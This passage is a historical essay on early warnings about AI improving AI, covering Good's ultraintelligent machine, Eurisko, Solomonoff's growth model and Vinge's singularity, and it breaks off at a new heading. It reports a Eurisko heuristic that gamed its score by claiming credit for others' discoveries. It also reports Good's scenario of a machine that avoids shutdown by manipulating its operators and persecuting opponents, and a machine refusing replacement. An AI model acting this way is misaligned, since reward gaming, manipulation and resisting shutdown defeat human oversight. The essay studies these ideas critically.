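# Early warnings about AI that improves AI, from I. J. Good to the Asilomar principles

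## What it means for an AI to improve AI

A computer program can improve by learning to play better draughts, by editing its own code, or by designing the program that will replace it. Between 1959 and 2017, mathematicians, computer scientists and technologists repeatedly singled out machines that design machines as the development after which artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control. Some wanted such machines soon and others dreaded them. They also disagreed about how able a machine would have to be, how fast events would then unfold, and whether people or the machine would start the process.

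Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains how his draughts program at IBM learned. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it could reach, and picked the move that led to the best score against an opponent who also played well. It stored positions with their scores and looked them up in later games. Samuel could also let it adjust how much weight each feature of the board carried. He reported that a program could learn to outplay its author in 8 to 10 hours of play. The program's knowledge of draughts grew, but its learning method and its aim stayed as Samuel had written them. He fixed by hand the rule that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent, and he noted that the opposite rule would produce a program that got better at giving its pieces away.

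Programs that edit their own code are common too. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), describes computer viruses that rewrite themselves only to look different to detection software, and that work no better afterwards. A more instructive example of his is a program that makes other programs run faster and can also be run on itself. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent. After a few more passes the gain falls to zero, because the faster version finds the same savings as the old one, only sooner.

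A program that designs its successor produces another program that can design programs. If the new program is better at design than the old one, its own successor should be better still, and the gains may continue. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that AI had not reached that point.

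### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and takeoff

A system improves itself recursively when its gains also make it better at producing further gains. In Yampolskiy's phrase, it "gets better at getting better". Buying more memory for a computer does not count, because it leaves the machine no better at improving itself, but a machine that engineered a faster type of memory might qualify. The entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* on the online forum LessWrong applies the same test to people. Each generation inherits the knowledge of the last and so does better, but the human brain has hardly changed in fifty thousand years, so the entry does not count human progress as recursive.

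*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of self-improvement can also run through a whole research organisation, with AI systems, people, automated tests and computers each doing part of the work. The process is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The word "self" can mislead, since it suggests a single program that rewrites its own code. Yampolskiy had earlier found the word difficult even for a single system, because it is hard to say what the "self" is if the system replaces most of its code in every generation. He found it simpler to speak of a system that creates a different and better one with the same goals.

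An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines, which design better ones in turn. Definitions differ on how rapid the rise must be. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, set no threshold because they think any would be fairly arbitrary. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for a change in which years of advances happen in months or less.

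Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and a hard takeoff lasts minutes, days or months. A hard takeoff is also known by the slang term "foom", which imitates the sound of something going up in flames.

Recursive self-improvement is a process, an intelligence explosion is one possible result of it, and takeoff is a period that could be long or short. A reader can accept one of these ideas without accepting the others.

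### From a helpful machine to one that people cannot follow

The worry behind most of the early statements is a chain of cause and effect. A machine helps people design a better machine. The better machine takes over more of the design work and does it faster, so its successor arrives sooner. People make fewer of the decisions and get less practice at finding mistakes. Eventually new machines appear faster than anyone can examine them.

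Any step in this chain may fail. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from universities and AI companies, list four sources of friction. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and data, which may run short. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. And some steps take a long time. A training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, can last three months or more.

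Whether the loop speeds up or dies away then depends on how much each round of effort produces. Suppose that machines do all the research, so that better machines also mean more research effort. Researchers use *r* for the number of times results double when effort doubles. If *r* is less than 1, progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. If *r* is greater than 1, each advance comes sooner than the one before.

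Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either fade or accelerate. I would not rely heavily on either paper's estimates.

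Both extrapolate from past research by people to a workforce of machines that does not yet exist. Even a loop that accelerates at first may not keep accelerating. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect limits of some kind to make growth level off in an S-curve, as usually happens in finite systems, but say nobody knows at what point it would start to slow.

### Three questions to put to every statement

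Writers who agree that "AI improving AI" is dangerous may have quite different events in mind. Three questions bring out the differences.

An AI that improves AI may improve its knowledge, as Samuel's draughts player did, or it may improve code, hardware, or the research that produces all of these. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the terms of self-improvement applied to everything from a model that corrects its own draft to systems that carry out AI research. They classed only 139 of the papers as automated research. The speed of improvement also depends on what is being improved. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a feedback loop through software takes about three months, because that is how long it takes to train a leading model. A loop through chip design takes many months, and one that depends on building new chip factories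 takes years. Yet they think the slow loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration. They give software alone about a 50 per cent chance of doing so, and software, chip design and chip production together about 90 per cent.

Writers have differed on how capable an AI must be to improve AI. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's later "seed AI" could start out modest. Yampolskiy considered the minimum unknown. He guessed that it was near human level but did not rule out less. He also saw a reason to suspect that human level is too low, since human programmers carry their own source code in their DNA and still do not understand how it gives rise to their intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Yampolskiy reports, required only a machine that can make a slightly more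 capable one. Repeating this step enough times would produce superintelligence if each gain in intelligence brought a proportionate gain in the ability to design, an assumption on which most of the argument depends.

AI systems that improve AI differ in who starts the changes and who approves them. In AI-initiated improvement, the system itself decides to begin and continue. In human-directed improvement, people order, select or approve the changes, even if an AI does the technical work. Many arrangements lie between the two. Chen and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person reviews each change from systems in which an automatic test judges the changes while people audit the outcome and decide what to release. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review. A person may also order the first change but never review later ones.

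A system's independence is also separate from its success. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes who selects and carries out revisions from what the revisions achieve. A system might choose all its own changes without improving, and a process might move very fast even if a company approves every step.

### A mechanism and an alarm condition

A chemist who explains why a mixture of gases explodes is making a claim about a mechanism. A factory manager who decides at what gas reading the workers must leave is setting an alarm condition, which is an observable event that should cause concern or action when it happens. The manager relies on the chemist's explanation but still has to choose the reading, because the explanation doesn't include one.

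Many of the early texts on AI predict what would happen once AI could improve itself, but don't explain how to tell whether that point is near. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that programs with a real capacity for self-improvement would set off a rapid evolutionary process. In the same passage, which Yampolskiy reprints, he admitted that it was hard to say how close this threshold was. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises Yudkowsky's argument of 1 December 2008 that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when someone turns it on itself.

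Good described how AI could improve AI, but he did not call for a stop to it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A few lines of the paper have since become the standard quotation on the subject, and a Gizmodo article presents them as "a simple and elegant proof". In those lines, Good was describing what he expected to follow from a machine he wanted, but at the start of a modern warning they can look like a signal he told people to watch for.

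Governments and companies have since named the mechanism as a concern. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the European Union's AI Act among the documents that mention it. After explaining how an explosion could work, Chan and colleagues separately address what to look for. They propose that companies report measurements such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of efficiency gains. Such measurements become an alarm condition once someone decides which value calls for action and what that action is.

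### The statements in order of date

- **1959:** Good writes that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion".
- **1965:** Good defines the ultraintelligent machine, in the paper that appeared in print with the date 1966.
- **1993:** Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicts that superhuman intelligence will end the human era.
- **1999 to 2007:** Yudkowsky and others develop the idea of seed AI.
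- **2008:** Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debate whether a single project could leave the rest of the world behind.
- **2014 to 2017:** Scientists and technologists, among them the physicist Stephen Hawking, take the warning to the general public.
- **2017:** The Asilomar principles, which grew out of a conference in California, call for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively.

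## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1970

Irving John Good, born in London in 1916, was a mathematician who spent the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) records that he was for a time the main statistician in a team there under Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. James Barrat, who interviewed Good's friends for a book, writes in an excerpt from it, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that the two men also talked about intelligent machines. Between 1958 and 1965 Good wrote three texts describing machines that design better machines, and in 1970 he asked what people should do about such machines. His accounts differ greatly in how clever the first machine has to be, and his hopes for the outcome also changed.

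### Turing, von Neumann and McCulloch

In 1951 Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. His reason, given in the longer extract in *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, was that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing was describing machines that learn, but in these passages none of them designs a successor.

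The mathematician John von Neumann had come closer to that idea in lectures in December 1949, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline on LessWrong (lukeprog, 2012). He said that an automaton below a critical size can only build simpler automata, but that above this size the process can become "explosive", because each automaton can produce others more complex than itself. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described von Neumann's proposal in 1952 and added that such a machine, because it could learn, could make other machines better adapted to their surroundings. In these passages, neither man compared the machines with human beings or estimated how quickly one generation would follow another.

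### The lecture at IBM

Good traced his own idea to 1951. In 1962 he attached a note to the word "explosive" citing a page of the 1951 *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, and in 1965 he cited the same page after the words "intelligence explosion". The page is from his review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951). These citations are not evidence that he had already thought of a machine designing a better machine in 1951.

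Good certainly had the idea of an intelligence explosion by 17 December 1958, when he lectured at an IBM laboratory in New York State. Barrat dates the idea to talks Good gave in 1962, which is nearly four years too late. IBM printed the lecture in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about the perceptron, a network of simple artificial nerve cells. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, wanted it to sort shapes into classes without anyone first programming the differences between them.

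In the lecture, Good defined learning in a way that comes close to recursive self-improvement. An organisation with an aim has some procedure for achieving it, and it learns if it changes that procedure in response to experience so that the procedure tends to improve. The method for making those changes is also a procedure, which Good called type II. If experience improves that method too, the organisation's learning is of type II, and there can be further types above it. Samuel's draughts program had a fixed learning method, so it learned only in the ordinary sense. Good did not use these types when he discussed the explosion on the last page of the lecture.

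There he imagined people designing a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and putting it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, he wrote. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result would be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not explain how.

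Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a "critical size", so very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because partial successes there would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988.

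### A lizard, a baby and Newton

Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a 1962 anthology, described the path to the first ultraintelligent machine in more detail. He suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so he thought most of the difficulty lay before the human stage. He expected a machine with a baby's latent intelligence to cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and one with Newton's intelligence or better to cost only a small percentage more than the baby.

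People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. It would need to be taught its own construction because Good expected to train it much as one trains a child, by demonstration, reward and punishment, and a machine trained this way could be brilliant without knowing how it works. But in the IBM lecture Good had allowed that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, in which case they could teach the machine little about how it works.

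Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it. Medicine would make major advances every month. The machines would also have to give political and economic advice, because their success would create problems such as overpopulation as disease disappeared and unemployment as robots took over work.

Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to merge. He called this "a possible route to world government" and added a joke on the *Communist Manifesto*. The passage is playful, but the summit is very different from United Nations control, because the two machines would settle the future of world politics without consulting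 the governments that owned them.

"For what it is worth", he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### The argument of 1965, premise by premise

The famous version comes near the start of a long paper that is mostly about memory, meaning and the brain. Good drafted it in 1963 and amended it the following year. He gave the core of the argument in two sentences, and a claim about cost two paragraphs later. Together they make four steps:

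1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
4. If people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

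Good's definition demands far more than his argument needs. It requires a machine to be far better than the best poet, the best chemist and the best diplomat, but the argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines. A machine that surpassed its makers at design but could not write poetry might set off the same process. In his IBM lecture, Good had required only a machine "good enough" for the job, which fits the argument better, although he gave no way to measure it.

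Good may have seen no great difference between a machine that could design better machines and one that met his definition of ultraintelligence. In the 1965 paper he thought it very possible that natural language, or something like it, is essential to scientific imagination. If he was right, a machine without language would be a poor inventor, and a good designer would need many other abilities too. But if he was wrong, an intelligence explosion could begin long before any machine met his definition, and anyone who waited for an ultraintelligent machine before acting would act too late.

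The definition also contains part of the conclusion. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being, so human intelligence is far behind before the machine has designed anything, and the intelligence explosion can only widen the gap.

Machine design is clearly an intellectual activity, but it is less obvious why a machine that designs better than people could design something better than itself. The unstated premise is presumably that people designed the first such machine. If the best machine people can make is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, which is the machine itself. This inference is reasonable provided a better machine is possible and the first machine has the same materials, laboratories and time as its makers had.

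Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but a large organisation would need many years to build the first one. To improve on that work, the machine would have to outdo the whole organisation, not just one person. Good had part of an answer in the 1962 essay, where he pointed out that machines could exchange thoughts far faster than a human committee, which has to use speech. A group of connected machines might well outdo a laboratory, but somebody would first have to pay for the group.

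The weakest part of Good's argument is the word "unquestionably." Suppose that intelligence could be measured, and that the first machine has one unit of it. It designs a machine with 1.5 units, which designs one with 1.75, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches two units. Or suppose that each machine is 10 per cent better than the last but takes ten years to build. Intelligence then rises without limit, but only at about 1 per cent a year. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink from one generation to the next and generations that do not take longer and longer to build. Researchers now express this condition by asking whether *r* is greater than 1, and Good's two sentences give no reason to think it holds.

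Three years earlier, in his 1962 essay, Good had been more careful. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses, but he thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can grow too large. But he found other explanations for the limits of human brains more acceptable, and these would not apply to a machine. A neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and the head may be about as large as it can be without making the body top-heavy.

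The same pages record doubts from two other people. R. A. Fairthorne had warned Good privately that experiments on small artificial networks might mislead, because large networks could behave differently, as large structures do in mechanical engineering. An editor of the anthology added a closing comment that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, now seems a poor one, but designing ever more intelligent machines could be such a problem. Good did not include any of these reservations alongside the word "unquestionably" in 1965.

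In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

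The reasoning behind "double the cost" seems to rest on the scale of intelligence from the lizard to Newton. If Newton's brain was built on much the same plan as anyone else's, the difference between ordinary and exceptional intelligence should be cheap. But an ultraintelligent machine must far surpass Newton, and the small differences between people are a weak guide to what that would take. Twice the money may buy twice the components, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to arrange them. Marvin Minsky, quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, defended a safer claim that doesn't depend on cost. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop".

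If Good was right about the price, builders would have little reason to stop at human level, and ultraintelligence might soon follow. Human-level machines could be in use for decades before anyone could afford an ultraintelligent one if he was badly wrong. That error would not affect his argument about design, which applies only once an ultraintelligent machine exists. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

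### What the usual quotation leaves out

Writers who quote Good usually begin with his definition of an ultraintelligent machine and end with his claim that the first one is the last invention people need ever make. Barrat noticed that they tend to omit the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on such a machine. He connects this claim with the Cold War and with Good's experience at Bletchley Park, where early computers had helped to defeat Germany.

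*All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, ends Good's sentence about the last invention with a full stop after "ever make". Good's own sentence goes on to add a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Without this condition, he seems to promise that a single invention will take care of all the rest, when his promise depends on a machine that will help people control it.

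The condition is also odd, because people who needed the machine's advice on how to control it would be poorly placed to judge that advice. Good still found this kind of reliance attractive in 1982. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he observed that philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, and suggested that one might build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve them.

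Good was less sure that the machine would benefit humanity than his first sentence suggests. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". But he warned that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant, which could make the value negative. He also listed other ethical problems, including whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an obsolete ultraintelligent machine.

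Good also later dropped the idea of a selfish machine, one that would not want to design a much better machine because the better one would replace it. He had considered this possibility in 1962, and in 1965 he credited it to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to put itself out of a job. Both times he suggested that people could let the machine improve itself instead, by growing larger or acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition".

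Good deals with the machine's reluctance but ignores what it reveals. A machine that refuses an order so that it can keep its place is not docile, and his remedy would make it more powerful. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarise his proposal as machines smart enough to make themselves smarter. But in Good's main case a machine designs another machine, a task that people give it in the 1958 and 1962 versions. Improving itself is the alternative for a machine that objects to being replaced.

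### Safeguards by 1980, and a change of mind

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good argued that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980, but he named no event in the development of computers that should prompt the discussion or cut it short.

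Good also considered the suggestion that people could switch off the power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators. It could advise its owners to pay them well and to choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, if they can, just as they should with politicians.

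This is a serious objection to his own 1965 condition that people keep control by taking the machine's advice, because in the 1970 article the machine escapes control by giving advice that sounds sensible each time. Vernor Vinge wrote in *The coming technological singularity* that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea, which is fair to the 1965 paper but less fair to the 1970 article.

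Good did not regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. If machines replaced people and were not conscious, he wrote, they would leave a "zombie world" with nobody to take an interest in it. He valued such a world at zero and preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he judged the value of those societies to be negative.

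Good's last known comment on the subject was more pessimistic. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it Good recalled the sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared humanity to lemmings and thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

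Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The lines Barrat prints show only that he had changed his mind about what would happen to people. In 1962 Good had imagined an American and a Russian machine settling their countries' rivalry by joining together, but in 1998 he gave rivalry between countries as the reason nobody would be able to stop. He did not withdraw the claim that machines would design better machines, and he gave no new argument about how they would do it.

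## From Good to Vinge, 1970 to 1993

Good had hoped that people would agree on safeguards by 1980. By then, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had spent four years on a program meant to improve its own methods of discovery. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out how fast a research community made of machines might grow. Vernor Vinge later gave the idea a name and publicly forecast a range of dates for it.

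### Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. One was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to try a more general version if examples were scarce. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM started from 115 concepts in set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were a poor guide to numbers, and AM had no way of making new heuristics.

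Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as its concepts, so a heuristic that altered concepts could also alter heuristics. This was close to what Good had called type II learning, in which experience improves the method of learning as well. The program kept lists of tasks with reasons for doing each. It took the task with the strongest reasons, ran the heuristics that applied to it, and recorded the results. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), follows one such cycle, which began with a heuristic labelled H12:

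1. H12 had often succeeded. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that often succeeded, so Eurisko added that task to a list.
2. When the task came up, Eurisko copied H12 and loosened its preliminary test. The original required several conditions together, and the copy required only one of them.
3. The copy passed the preliminary test more often, but a fuller test showed that it was relevant no more often than H12.
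4. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace "and" with "or" in such a test.
5. Eurisko applied these new heuristics only some of the time and kept records of how they did. One of them, and a variant of another, became permanent.

The gain was small, but it was a gain in the program's ability to make further gains.

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat had never played it. He entered 146 concepts by hand, and Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and drew new design rules from the results. Most fleets in the 1981 national tournament had about 20 large ships. Eurisko's had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won. Eurisko also exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's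 crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left 100 after the first hit, still enough to run the ship.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new Eurisko fleet won again. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he had gone through the results, deleting heuristics he thought bad and rewarding those he liked.

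### Why it stalled, and whether anyone worried

Lenat let Eurisko edit its main control loop, hoping for useful changes, but the edits "always resulted in bugs". Eurisko also replaced functions elsewhere in its code with faster or more general ones, which sometimes improved the program but caused many errors. In 500 hours of running on mathematics, it produced 11 valuable heuristics, but Lenat considered none of them both powerful and specific to the field.

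Lenat blamed the way he had written the heuristics. A random change to a short piece of code often gives something meaningful, but it usually breaks a page of code. He split the heuristics into smaller parts, cutting the average length from 60 lines to 3, and the success rate rose. But new subjects needed new kinds of parts, and Eurisko seldom found these itself. LessWrong's entry on Eurisko adds that people had to supply many concepts and starting heuristics for every new subject. This led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

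Ken Haase of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rebuilt parts of both programs and found a more general obstacle. In *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), he argued that a discovery program stops unless it can use its new concepts in the next round of discovery. The heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers worked only once, because it could do nothing with what it had produced. The same condition applies to any self-improving system, which must be able to build on one improvement to make the next.

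Some of Eurisko's faults look more serious now than they did then. A heuristic labelled H59 quickly reached a score of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat watched it closely and found that it waited for a valuable new conjecture and then added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he moved a small part of the code out of their reach. That was presumably enough to contain Eurisko, which broke its own control loop whenever it edited that code. A more capable program might have found a way around the barrier.

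Neither Lenat nor Johnson presented Eurisko as a danger. Lenat described H59 as a bug, and Johnson, whose article was full of curiosity about the program, wrote that it "had learned how to cheat". Haase recalled that AM had seemed to bring the "dream" of super-intelligent machines close, and complained that they had not arrived. The organisers of the Traveller tournament did want Eurisko to stop competing, and told Lenat they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won a third time.

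### Solomonoff's community of machines

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) called the development of a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement a "critical point" in AI. He did not think Eurisko had reached that point, because Lenat had been unable to get it to devise good heuristics for itself. Lenat had reported that a few of the heuristics it devised survived, so the two men may have disagreed mainly about what counted as good.

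Solomonoff listed self-improvement as one of several milestones. He thought a general theory of problem solving would come first, most likely within 2 to 25 years. Self-improving machines and machines that could read English might follow 5 to 10 years later, and machines with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science a few years after that. He then asked how long it would take such machines to match, and then far exceed, the whole community of computer scientists.

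His model has three quantities. The size of the research community, people and machines together, is *c*, and it starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1. Yearly spending on machine researchers is *R*, where *R* = 1 would buy a machine community as large as the human one in a year at the starting price. Two equations connect them:

*dc/dt = Rx*

*d(ln x)/dt = Ac*

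The first means that the community grows faster when people spend more or when computing gets cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff took the cost of computing to halve every four years with human researchers alone, which makes *A* about 0.173. Once machines had doubled the community, the cost would halve every two years. Together the equations give:

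*dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R*

Because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time for any spending above zero. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year, *R* would be 0.1 and the "infinity point" would arrive about 11 years later, around 2036. Growth would look unremarkable for most of that time. The community would take a little over five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold, but only about one more year to reach a hundred times its original size.

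Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely. The equations leave out two important obstacles. In his model, a community of fixed size keeps halving the cost of computing every four years forever, no matter how many easy improvements it has already used up, and new machines appear as soon as someone pays for them, with no wait for factories. Solomonoff acknowledged part of the problem when he wrote that past progress had depended on new technologies such as the transistor, and that confidence in undiscovered ones was a matter of faith. Even so, his model improves on Good's "unquestionably" because readers can see which assumption produces the explosion and challenge it.

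He worried that people might not be able to adapt. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and he asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He wanted intelligent machines to explain each new technology and predict its social effects, and thought people would be foolish to use anything the machines could not make them understand. Like Good in 1965, he relied on the machines' advice and did not ask whether they might deliberately mislead people.

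### Vinge's four routes

Vinge wrote about the subject in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to the source list in his later paper. He presented that paper, *The coming technological singularity*, in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version in its Winter 1993 issue.

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which people's existing models of the future no longer work. The mathematician Stan Ulam had recalled John von Neumann using the word "singularity" for a coming break in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essential part. He predicted that the means to create it would exist within thirty years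 and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He described four ways it might happen:

- Researchers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman intelligence.
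- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human brain.

None of these has to begin with a machine that designs its successor. Vinge expected that step to come later, because a greater intelligence would speed up all progress, and he saw no reason to exclude the creation of still greater intelligences. He compared the change to the rise of human beings. Natural selection has to test solutions in the world, while people can test many in their heads, thousands of times faster. The comparison is more helpful for problems that a mind can simulate than for those where a designer has to build something and wait to see whether it works.

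Vinge also doubted that speed alone was enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight. He called a human-like mind that only ran faster "weakly superhuman" and thought a "strongly superhuman" mind would be profoundly different. Solomonoff's model counts machines as extra computer scientists, so it requires only weakly superhuman minds.

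Vinge thought making people more intelligent with computers was probably much easier than building an AI from nothing. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and thought the internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else. In that case, many people would be contributing to it through ordinary work on networks and software, without thinking of themselves as AI researchers.

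### The symptoms and the surprise

Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work. Anyone can observe part of this change in employment figures. But he didn't specify a level of unemployment that would mean the Singularity was near, and jobs can disappear for many other reasons.

Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, he said, a radical idea took decades to enter the general culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He predicted that people in other creative fields would come to share science-fiction writers' difficulty in seeing past the near future, and he had already heard comic-book writers worry about it. These are impressions, and he proposed no way to measure them.

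Computer hardware was easier to measure, though nobody knew how much of it a mind required. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. Most expected machines to match the brain in ten to forty years.

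Vinge also said that if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. This was the most testable of his signs, since it was measurable and had an approximate date. But continued improvement in hardware would not show that a superhuman mind was close.

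Vinge thought people would be least likely to foresee the event that mattered most. It might surprise even the researchers responsible, and he imagined one of them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". The human era might end within a month or two, or even a day or two. Later writers would expect developers to guard such work closely, but the researchers Vinge imagined do not know that they have anything to guard. People might be able to use the symptoms he described to recognize the decade in which the event would happen, but a laboratory could not use them to work out which experiment to stop.

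### Why he thought a ban would fail

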